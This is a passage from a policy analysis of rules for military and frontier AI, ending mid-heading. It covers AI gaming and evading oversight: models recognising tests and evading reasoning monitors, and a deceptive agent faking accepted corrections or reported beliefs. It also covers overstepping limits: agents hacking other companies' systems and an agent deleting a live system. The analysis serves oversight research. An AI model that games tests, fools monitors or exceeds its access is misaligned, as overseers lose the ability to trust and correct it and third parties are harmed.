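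The same memorandum may make it harder for developers to shut down or fix a faulty system. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable or materially modify a system without the government's knowledge and approval if US personnel depend on it. Troops have good reason to want this rule, because a vendor could otherwise cut off their software during a mission. But a developer that discovered a hidden fault would need the government's approval before it could withdraw or repair the model.

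### The Minab school strike and two other failures

A strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab during the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on February 28, 2026. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Palantir, whose Maven system helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

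Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26.

None of these accounts suggests that a model pursued an aim of its own. If the intelligence was out of date, a perfectly aligned model could have recommended the same target. Minab is therefore a strong argument for checking data and slowing approvals, but it is not evidence about misalignment.

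The next table compares this failure with two others. In one, an operator trusts a recommendation because it looks correct. In the other, a model behaves well in tests but differently in use.

| Text | Strike on outdated intelligence | Operator over-trusts a recommendation | Model behaves differently in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration | Partly: care in use and data sources that officials can audit | Yes: training to reduce automation bias | Only after someone notices |
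| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Partly: covers the weapon and whoever authorizes it, but not separate targeting software | Partly, for weapons: trained operators and clear displays | For weapons, possibly through tests for emergent behavior; otherwise only after someone notices |
| NATO principles | Partly: lawfulness and human responsibility | Partly: appropriate judgment and care | Only after someone notices |
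| REAIM documents | Partly: lawfulness and human responsibility | Partly: human involvement | Only through general safeguards |

Military AI rules are strongest on over-trust, which matters for passive loss of control. Training can teach officers to doubt a recommendation, but they also need time and separate evidence to reject a bad one. An officer who lacks both is equally unlikely to catch a misaligned model, so a rule that gave operators more of either would help with both over-trust and misalignment.

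### Tests that a model can recognize

Military testers ordinarily run a system many times under conditions like those in the field, count the failures, and assume that it will fail about as often in use. If it gets through *n* independent trials without failing, they can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below roughly 3/*n*. After 3,000 trials without a failure, that limit is one failure in 1,000 uses.

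The calculation breaks down if a model can recognize tests. Suppose it recognizes a fraction *r* of them and always behaves well when it does, but would otherwise fail at the same rate *p* as in the field. Testers then see failures at a rate of (1 − *r*) × *p*, and the most they can conclude is that

*p* < 3 / (*n* × (1 − *r*))

If the model recognizes 90% of tests, 3,000 trials without a failure show only that it fails less than once in 100 uses. Testers would need 30,000 such trials to show that it fails less than once in 1,000. If it recognizes every test, no number of trials is enough. Testers also don't know what share of tests the model recognizes, since it may recognize a test without giving any sign of it.

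Frontier models already show signs of recognizing tests, according to recent system cards, which developers publish with new models to describe their abilities and test results. OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), reports more signs that the model recognized it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. A model that recognizes a test won't necessarily behave worse outside it, but its good behavior in the test is no longer strong evidence of how it will behave in the field.

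Military exercises probably give a capable model plenty of clues that it is being tested, such as invented countries, units that don't exist and unusually tidy data. The problem hardly arises for a small image classifier on a drone, which can't reason about why someone is showing it a picture. Conventional testing could therefore remain adequate for many weapons but fail for the general-purpose agents that help plan their use.

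More varied testing won't solve this. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that a weapon trained partly for the tropics could still get worse there if engineers keep adjusting it to do well in European tests. Tropical tests would reveal that problem, but they wouldn't expose a model that recognizes those tests too and behaves differently during them.

The directive requires monitoring after a weapon enters service to catch later changes, and more tests if the weapon's design or environment changes enough. This is a sensible way to catch malfunctions, but a model that passed the first tests by recognizing them could pass the new ones in the same way. Testers would learn more by comparing the model's behavior in exercises with records of what it did on real missions.

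### Military exemptions in civilian rules

Civilian rules for frontier AI address misalignment more than military rules do, but the strongest of them exempt military use. The EU AI Act exempts purely military systems, but a company that also sells such a system to civilians must comply for those sales. Under the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models, the developer of a very capable model on the EU market must assess systemic risks even if an army is among its customers.

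The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI excludes national defense. AI safety research can have the same gap. The World Internet Conference recommends that, where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, developers test for dangerous capabilities before deployment, set limits in advance, and keep the option of human takeover or shutdown. That would be good advice for a ministry buying a model to help choose targets, but the conference's report covers only non-military settings.

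Civilian AI rules can still affect armed forces despite these exemptions. The Atlantic Council's *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense* warns defense officials that such rules can change which products companies build, raise the cost of military systems, and influence how courts view military AI. It treats these effects mainly as risks to manage, but if the rules make products safer, someone worried about misalignment would see that as a benefit.

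An October 2024 US framework for frontier AI in national security prohibited some uses, including in the nuclear firing chain, and required risk assessments before deployment. Trump's June 2026 memorandum rescinded the presidential memorandum that the framework accompanied, along with the associated guidance. Agencies have to write a replacement policy and could restore a requirement to assess models before use, but the order to adopt AI faster makes a demanding requirement less likely.

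### Proposals for new military rules

The simplest way to bring frontier models under the existing weapons rules would be to change what counts as a weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that an AI-enabled kill chain (the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike) should itself count as a weapon system. This change would probably bring parts of Maven under the directive's testing rules. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* favors tightening the current definitions because people already confuse them.

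Simmons-Edler and colleagues would define the systems by how they behave. A system would need extra oversight if it met two criteria:

1. It depends on machine learning in a way that creates risks such as misidentifying targets, escalating unpredictably or getting worse after deployment.
2. The machine learning helps to decide, or advises on, the use of lethal force, with some autonomy and with or without human oversight.

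This definition avoids the argument over how much autonomy a weapon needs to count as autonomous. It would cover a model that recommends targets even if an officer approves every strike. But it would miss an agent that runs a cyber operation or manages supplies without advising on lethal force, and such an agent could also escape human control. Even a better definition would only determine which systems get extra scrutiny, and reviewers would still need a way to find a misaligned model among them.

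In *The Controllability Trap*, Sahoo (2026) proposes a way to measure control over military AI agents while they are working. Sahoo describes failures such as an agent formally accepting a correction but carrying on much as before, or taking many small, authorized steps that together do something irreversible. The system would score six aspects of control from 0 to 1 and use the lowest as the overall score. Below 0.6, agents could take only reversible actions. Below 0.2, they would switch to preset safe behavior.

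In Sahoo's imagined scenario, eight drones watch a river crossing. An enemy feeds them false sensor data about a valuable target, and the commander orders them to disregard it. One drone acknowledges the order but redirects only 40% of its sensor time. The overall score falls to 0.58, which restricts the whole group until the commander resets that drone's beliefs.

The scenario also reveals a weakness that Sahoo doesn't discuss. The drone's score for obeying corrections is 0.67, which is above the level that triggers an alert. The restriction takes effect only because another score, for the gap between the drones' beliefs and the commander's, has fallen to 0.58. Otherwise, the mission would have continued with extra monitoring. The belief score depends on agents reporting their confidence accurately, so a deceptive agent could avoid the restriction by reporting the beliefs the commander expects.

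Sahoo's limits on actions are more promising because they work whatever the agent's motive. The commander sets an "irreversibility budget", each action uses some of it, and the agent must stop for approval when it runs out. Software outside the agent's control restricts its tools. Someone still has to score each action sensibly, and a budget that suits surveillance may be useless for missile defense, where waiting for approval could mean being hit. Sahoo also proposes checking whether the agent still obeys by sending it small corrections that look like routine commands. These are harder to recognize than ordinary tests, but an agent could comply with trivial corrections and resist an important one.

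### Where to deal with misalignment

Adding misalignment to military norms has some advantages. The Pentagon's directive is due for review every year, and similar wording already appears in allied texts. Armed forces also know which networks and weapons a model can reach, but its developer may not. If a ministry retrains a model on classified data, only people with security clearances can test the result.

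However, a campaign that put misalignment first could lose allies, because many supporters of military AI rules are worried about other problems. Kritski and Almeida (2026), in *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*, call for limits on autonomous weapons but dismiss machines deciding to exterminate humanity as a "fantasy". They focus on how people use AI and how it affects their judgment. Campaigning for better tests and tighter permissions might keep such allies.

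Finding misalignment is mostly a job for developers, who can't yet do it reliably but have a better chance than defense ministries. Developers have the training data and earlier versions of the model, and can examine its internal workings while there is still time to retrain it. A defense ministry usually gets a finished product and has fewer specialists.

This reduces what a military rule can plausibly achieve. The rule in the earlier example removed 10% of the military risk. If misaligned models account for half of the military risk and the rule does nothing about them, it must remove 20% of the other half to achieve the same reduction. Limits on what agents may do could make up some of the difference, because they reduce the damage from both misaligned and merely faulty models.

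Someone working on military norms should therefore probably focus on those limits and on what a ministry receives from its suppliers. A contract could require the developer to hand over its misalignment tests for the exact version it delivers, including any signs that the model recognized it was being tested. It could also require people with the necessary clearances to run new tests whenever the ministry retrains the model or connects it to another network.

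## Rules for frontier AI developers

A defense ministry can ask a supplier for its misalignment test results only if the supplier has run the tests. Rules for frontier developers are meant to make companies run these tests, act on the results, and tell someone outside the company when a model does something dangerous.

### How a rule works

Whether a rule covers a company usually depends on training compute, revenue or both. A covered company has to publish a safety framework, which explains which dangers it tests for, which test results would require action and what it would do in response. For example, it might promise to delay releasing a model that can switch off the software that monitors it.

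The company then runs the tests in its framework and records how risky the model appears to be. Under stricter rules, outside testers examine the model and outside auditors check whether the company did what it said it would. The company must also report serious incidents, such as a model breaking into computers it had no permission to use, to a government office. The government can fine a company that skips any of these steps.

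A weak early step undermines the later ones. An auditor can't fault a company for breaking a promise it never made in its framework, and a regulator can't investigate an incident it never hears about.

### Three laws and an accord

The table compares the EU AI Act and its code of practice, California's SB 53, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on September 29, 2026.

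| Step | EU AI Act and code | SB 53 | RAISE Act | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Training compute above 10²⁵ operations creates a presumption of "systemic risk" | Above 10²⁶ operations; the main duties also require revenue above $500 million | Much the same as SB 53 | The company's signature |
| Safety framework | Yes, for the EU's AI Office | Yes, published | Yes, published | No, but a roadmap for technical controls |
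| Risk assessment | Required; the code names loss of control | Required, with a published summary | Required, with a published summary | Internal monitoring of capabilities and alignment |
| Outside checks | The code expects outside testing, with exceptions | Not required, but companies disclose any they use | Much the same as SB 53 | An external auditor |
| Incident reports | Within 2 to 15 days under the code | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | None to the government |
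| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | None |
| Status | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 | First deadlines on December 31, 2026 |

The EU has the strictest rules on paper. The AI Act's duties apply to every developer that sells a sufficiently capable model there. Companies can choose whether to sign the EU's code of practice, and Meta refused in 2025, but a company that rejects the code has to show in some other way that it meets those duties.

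The difference in penalties could matter a lot. Suppose a company with $50 billion in revenue would lose $100 million by delaying a model for more testing, and expects a 20% chance of getting caught if it skips the tests. Skipping them saves money on average unless the fine is more than $500 million. The EU could fine this company up to $1.5 billion. California would have to prove more than 500 separate violations to fine it more than $500 million. Companies also fear lawsuits and bad publicity, so even a small fine can have some effect, but a $1 million fine is unlikely to delay a major release by itself.

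In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI finds the state laws' transparency requirements substantially identical. New York gives its financial regulator some power to write more detailed rules, though Bullock doubts that a state agency could supervise California companies as rigorously as a federal one could. Illinois has a similar law that also requires audits, but the companies choose and pay their auditors, and the law gives no agency explicit power to set auditing rules. Bullock expects auditors to compete by being easy on their customers.

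The White House Accord has the same problem, and it isn't a law. The administration was under pressure because OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their AI agents went rogue and hacked into other companies' systems, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*. The one-page document calls for each company to have internal controls on its models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an external auditor, and a board committee to receive the reports. Trump called it "morally binding" but announced no way of enforcing it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

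The signatories are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. They did not agree on dates until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company should form its team, hire its auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by December 31. By January 31, 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to have held a board committee meeting. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet all of its deadlines before its auditor had examined any model.

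The accord at least addresses the right subject for preventing loss of control. The companies promised controls that "monitor the alignment of models" and stop them from accessing digital systems in unexpected ways, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. If the January standards are specific, auditors could check compliance with them and legislators could copy them.

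The accord's critics and supporters mostly disagree about whether self-regulation can work. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers the accord a positive step toward a self-regulatory standard, although it leaves other questions open. Desai (2026), the chief executive of an auditing firm, sees a giant loophole and asks in *Schellman CEO* who will audit the auditors. Desai's firm sells accredited AI audits and would benefit from stricter requirements, but Bullock, who has no such commercial interest, has the same worry about Illinois.

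On November 9, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed another voluntary agreement, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the agreement has no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Companies can choose which voluntary agreements to join, which a law would not allow. Meta has joined the White House Accord but neither the EU code nor the Paris Call, while Microsoft has joined the Paris Call but not the accord.

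### Compliance and enforcement so far

The best evidence of how companies respond to these laws comes from California, and it is mixed. Most leading developers publish fairly detailed frameworks, but several did so before SB 53 required it, so the law can't be the only reason. Bullock describes xAI's framework as bare-bones, covering safety practices only in general terms. It still complies with the law, and California has no realistic way to demand more.

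The clearest attempt to use SB 53 against a developer is a private lawsuit. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, a nonprofit and a law firm filed a class action in San Francisco. Duball reports that they accuse OpenAI of breaking California's computer-crime law and cite SB 53 to argue that the agents' autonomy is no defense. If a court accepts that argument, developers could owe damages for what their agents do, which might worry them more than the state's fines.

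Duball also describes a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about security months before the hack. In company emails, executives asked for faster testing, which then went ahead without appropriate security checks. A safety framework is supposed to prevent this, but it can only do so if someone outside the company can find out about such lapses before they cause harm.

In June 2026 the US government used export controls, not any of these rules, to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 because of a vulnerability. This was its most forceful action against a frontier model, and in practice Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public. The government can therefore act within days when it is alarmed enough. Bullock calls the legal basis potentially questionable and notes that Anthropic got no due process, so other companies could learn little about how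 to avoid the same treatment.

The US government also has a voluntary program for reviewing models before release, under an executive order of June 2. Three months later, in the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies were still asking the president to publish the framework for these reviews. Without seeing the framework, outsiders can't judge whether companies comply with it.

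Few other countries have better systems for reporting AI incidents and near misses. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable ones.

### Proposals before Congress

In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed some of the most detailed federal rules, including mandatory independent testing of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The rules would cover only developers with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending, according to Quartz (2026). Companies would have to test for biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control, and AI that speeds up AI development. The government could block or delay a release that posed a catastrophic risk.

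*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) expanded on this in November with five principles for legislation. Companies would have to assess risks and accept outside tests and audits. They would also host embedded evaluators, who are outside experts with nearly the same access as employees. Anthropic has already begun working with such evaluators. The other two principles would limit how fast AI can improve itself and let the government slow frontier development, including by blocking risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first.

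Anthropic's private draft bill was less ambitious than its public proposals. On October 16, Politico published the confidential draft, which the company had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Under the draft, evaluators wouldn't need a license. The government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, which would be hard to prove for a model that hides its aims. The bill would also override some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

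The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft in Congress, has a more developed model for outside audits. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan negotiated the draft, which would give the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation $100 million a year and the power to license auditors, revoke their licenses and set rules on conflicts of interest. The draft would also let the Commerce Department set a minimum quality for safety frameworks, so a document like xAI's might no longer be enough.

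Bullock considers this the best federal framework proposed as of July 2026, but opposes passing it as written. The draft doesn't clearly require a company to fix the problems an auditor finds. It protects whistleblowers who report violations of federal law, but not those who report a serious danger that breaks no law. It would also suspend, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate AI development. Trahan's office has signaled that it might fix the auditing and whistleblower provisions.

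### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture means that an industry shapes the rules to benefit itself, for example by making them too expensive for smaller rivals to follow.

Amodei's June proposal largely avoids this problem because it would exempt start-ups with little revenue and modest spending. In the November essay, Amodei also rejects two provisions that a company writing its own rules might want. He says that federal law should mostly set a minimum that states can exceed, and that compliance shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with both points, although he considers Anthropic's own safety standards "woefully inadequate".

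The leaked bill gives Sacks a better argument, because it would have overridden state laws that Anthropic says it wants to preserve. OpenAI's proposal raises a similar concern. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that the proposal explains how to override state laws in far more detail than how to measure risks or who would assess them. If only the part overriding state laws became law, AI companies would face less regulation.

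Some critics of the industry share Sacks's suspicion but want stronger rules. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic is winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. In a companion piece, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that Amodei's proposals don't work when examined in detail. Amodei compares outside monitoring of Anthropic to banking supervision, but banks take their supervisors seriously because the government can punish them.

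Anthropic's commercial interest is a good reason to have someone else write the bill, but a weak reason to reject mandatory testing. Evaluators who work inside AI companies and have the power to report to a regulator would be useful no matter who proposed them. A policy team without industry funding could identify the clauses in each company's draft that help the company most, such as limits on state law, and ask Congress to adopt the rest.

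### How tractable frontier rules are

Frontier rules have a major advantage because they need to reach only a few companies. The six signatories of the White House Accord include most of the leading American developers, and a government already knows who they are, where they are and what they make. Diplomats in Geneva, by contrast, have to persuade 128 states, some of which are at war.

Many people in the AI industry are also asking for action. On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed Amodei's call for a slowdown. The New York State Assembly (2026) posted a letter asking developers to agree on a pacing framework that third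 parties can verify, without treating it as a substitute for government action.

The executives' support should count for less than it might seem. They have endorsed slowing down in general, but the only thing most of them signed that autumn was a one-page document with no penalties. The employees may have more influence than one would expect from their numbers. Amodei says that when recruits tell rival companies they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, the rivals become more interested in that practice. This account flatters Anthropic, but it's plausible because AI companies compete fiercely for a small number of researchers. Employees are also the most likely to notice when a company ignores its own framework.

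Politics in Washington is the main obstacle to a stronger law. Trump opposes federal AI legislation, and House Speaker Mike Johnson has called consensus "elusive". Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 (Parekh 2026, in *AI*), so a bill may have a better chance of passing Congress. But Trump could veto it, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house. Companies will also keep lobbying on every draft.

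The usual argument against the United States acting alone is competition with China. If American companies spend months on tests while Chinese ones don't, the most capable models may eventually come from developers that American rules don't cover. Amodei answers that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China down, such as export controls on chips. His answer is convincing for a delay of weeks but weaker for longer delays, because the best Chinese models are only some months behind. A foreign developer has to follow EU rules if it sells in the EU, but once it has published a model for anyone to download, a regulator can do little about copies already in use.

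All these rules also depend heavily on what companies choose to look for and disclose. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) argues that current governance frameworks are not designed for loss of control, because risk-based regulation assumes that people can foresee harm, and rules that improve with experience assume that society can recover from early mistakes. The paper also finds too little monitoring after deployment. In December 2025, for example, an Amazon coding agent chose to fix a routine bug by deleting and rebuilding a live system, causing a 13-hour outage.

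Bollinger and colleagues recommend a monitoring body independent of AI developers. It could collect conversations that users post online and look for signs of deception, or check public internet records for an AI system that is copying itself. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience already runs a small version of this, the Loss of Control Observatory, which has documented hundreds of incidents. The body couldn't see a company's internal records and wouldn't reliably catch a loss of control as it happened. But it could reveal that a company had failed to report something, and a foundation could fund the body without waiting for Congress.

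A policy team may now do more good by strengthening existing laws than by promoting new ones. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a team working on a new frontier rule removed 0.00025 of the total risk. Suppose that the laws already in force would remove only 5% of the frontier risk if companies fully complied, compared with 30% for the new rule. Adoption is no longer in doubt, so a team would match the earlier result by raising the chance of compliance by about 0.7 percentage points:

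0.00025 ÷ (0.70 × 0.05) ≈ 0.007

That seems achievable for a few well-placed people. New York's financial regulator is about to start supervising companies whose technology it has never dealt with, and could use help deciding what a safety framework has to contain. The auditors hired under the White House Accord will need standards that don't come from the companies that hire them. A team could also compare each framework with what the company later did and send the discrepancies to California's attorney general, who can seek penalties under SB 53.

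## Oversight of AI used inside the companies that build it

California's and New York's laws require a company to publish a risk report on a model when it offers the model to someone else. By then the company may have spent months using the model to write code, run experiments and train its successor. The employees' version may also have fewer safeguards. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes companies doing research with "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request. Unlike a public chatbot, an internal agent may be able to read the company's private code, edit experiments and launch training runs.

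Until a company releases a model, outsiders know only what the company chooses to tell them about it. The mathematical results that OpenAI released in October 2026, for example, came from an internal model. Once a model is public, customers complain about it, researchers probe it and journalists report its failures.

A pause on releases can lengthen the period when a model is used only inside the company. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its misuse filters. This protects the public from criminals, but it doesn't protect Anthropic from a misaligned model it already uses internally. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the company also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model. That delay addresses the internal risk more directly. Companies also have a commercial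 reason to keep their best models to themselves, and in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expected competition to push them to do so.

### How a flaw could pass from one model to the next

Suppose a coding agent has learned to make software tests pass without fixing the fault. Its developers miss this because the results look right, and they ask the agent to write the program that grades its successor's answers during training. The grader rewards answers that merely look right, so the successor learns the same habit. When the developers ask the successor to check the grader, it finds nothing wrong. A few generations later, a much more capable model with wider access has the habit, and the developers don't know where it came from.

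The agent in this example has no plan, but a model that was trying to pass its aims to its successors could choose training examples that favored those aims, or not report a problem in a training run it was monitoring. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has warned that rare misalignment could compound across generations of models, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them".

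Whether a flaw spreads depends on how strongly each model influences the next and how much the reviewers catch. Suppose the flaw affects a share *f* of a model's work, that it would affect *k* times as much of the next model's work if nobody checked, and that reviewers catch a fraction *c* of the cases. Then

*f* (next model) = *k* × (1 − *c*) × *f*

and the flaw grows whenever *k* × (1 − *c*) is above 1. If *k* is 3, reviewers have to catch more than two-thirds of the cases. If they catch only half, a flaw in 0.1% of the work reaches about 0.76% after five generations. If they catch 70%, it shrinks to about 0.06%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a modest improvement in checking could matter a lot. They also show the danger of leaving the checking to models that share the flaw.

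An ordinary sign error in OpenAI's mathematical results spread in a similar way. It undermined an argument and other work that depended on it, so the company withdrew three manuscripts the day after publishing the results. Very few people can check a company's training code the way anyone could check those manuscripts.

### How much of the research AI already does

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) defines leading a task as completing most of it from a broad prompt, under human supervision. Anthropic weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings, so the figure would be too high if Claude overrates its contribution.

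OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how often agents succeed at the tasks researchers give them. In October, agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, without anyone stepping in, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The mix of tasks changed over those months, so the rise may only reflect researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate. The 46% also excludes the tasks researchers did themselves, so it can't be compared with Anthropic's 26%.

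The success rate varies a lot by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents failed 75% of the complex coding tasks involved in running finished models. They did best at monitoring training runs, work that would also give a misaligned model a good opportunity to hide a fault in its successor.

The best outside evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models and spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic. It estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, though it had no controlled experiment to confirm this.

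This work still depends heavily on people. OpenAI's researchers complained about their agents' judgment, and Amodei says that models can't yet build their successors without human intervention. But a flaw can spread even before a laboratory is fully automated if people accept some of the model's work without checking it properly.

### What the law requires

The three main laws do cover internal use to some extent. The table follows Kwon and Casper's reading of them as of January 2026.

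| Question | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does internal use count? | Yes | Yes, if the company develops, deploys or operates the model at least partly in New York | Probably, for use within the EU, but nobody has tested this |
| What must the company do? | Explain how it assesses risks from internal use, and review its assessments before using a model "extensively internally" | The same | Assess and reduce systemic risks throughout the model's life |
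| What does the government receive? | A confidential summary of internal-use risks every quarter | The same, plus a registration every two years | A high-level safety framework; a detailed report once the model is on the market |
| What triggers a new assessment or disclosure? | An annual review of the framework, and changes that meet the company's own criteria | The same | Changes that the company considers material |
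| Does the law protect whistleblowers? | Yes, for employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents | No | Outside Kwon and Casper's comparison |

The state laws address the right danger by requiring a company's framework to cover the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms" during internal use. However, neither law defines "extensively". If three engineers try a model in January and the whole research staff relies on it by March, the company can decide when the use became extensive.

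The company also decides which changes to a model are large enough to disclose. It could assess a model in January and then give it new training and new tools every day in February without any single change meeting its criteria. The next quarterly summary might mention the result, but the company doesn't have to include the test data behind it, and neither state can independently check the summary.

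The EU's AI Act may apply to AI that a company uses internally, because it covers systems put into service "for own use". Kwon and Casper doubt that a company using AI to develop commercial models could claim the exemption for scientific research. The Act also treats a model as on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. A regulator could therefore argue that the detailed report is due when internal use begins, but companies would probably resist this until a court settled the question. The Act might not apply at all to AI used only in offices in California.

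The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in September 2025, would let officials demand a developer's code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). But its main penalty is a ban on releasing the model, which wouldn't deter a company that planned to keep the model to itself. Officials would also have to know a secret model existed before they could ask about it.

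### Notices, evaluators and incident reports

The simplest addition would be to require companies to notify the government before they start using a new model heavily. Under the state laws, the first summary could arrive after weeks of use. Amodei's November proposals, as Parekh describes them, would go further by requiring a risk assessment whenever a company begins training a frontier model or using it internally.

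Legislators would have to choose what triggers the notice. They could require it when the model does certain things, such as launching training runs or working with fewer safeguards, but officials would depend on the company to report this honestly. Or they could require it when the company uses more than a set amount of computing power to run the model. Kwon and Casper consider that easier to verify, though it might cover a harmless model that sorts documents and miss a dangerous one that makes a few important decisions. A rule could use both triggers.

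Incident reports already cover internal use, and the state laws require a company to note whether an incident was associated with that use. But someone has to notice an incident before the company can report it. In the example of the faulty grader, every test passed and there was nothing to report.

Outside evaluators working in the company have a better chance of finding such a fault. METR's visit to Anthropic is a useful trial. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, interviewed about 15 employees and took no payment. It reviewed internal data on performance, computing power and staffing but did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

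The visit gave the public a more accurate picture. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and admitted that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic has since said that it meets its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026).

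The visit also showed how much evaluators depend on the company. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers, which is a reasonable concern, but readers can't tell whether a redaction protects a trade secret or hides an embarrassing result. METR had negotiated the right to say when a redaction affected its findings. A law could give every evaluator that right and let them send the unredacted version to a regulator.

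### The waiting period

Amodei also wants a law that would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve the next one. Testers could use the wait to look for flaws that the model might otherwise pass on. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, which it calls an experiment, for models that advance the frontier. METR's assessment took 11 weeks, so a similar study would fit into 90 days but not 14.

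The wait would delay development by less than its full length, because researchers could keep using the previous model. Suppose that model doubles the speed of research and the new one would raise it to 2.5 times the unassisted speed. After a 90-day wait, the company would be 45 days of unassisted research behind, which it could make up in 18 days with the new model. If the new model instead raised research to four times the unassisted speed, catching up would take 45 days. The rule therefore delays development most when a model is a large advance, which is also when testers most need the time.

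A company could avoid the wait by splitting one large improvement into several small ones, unless the law measured progress since the last model that completed a wait. Anthropic's version also allows safety and security work to continue with the new model. Stopping that work would have serious drawbacks, but a misaligned model could do a lot of damage through it, for example by weakening the tests for its successor. Evaluators should probably check this work first.

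### Whether outsiders can get in

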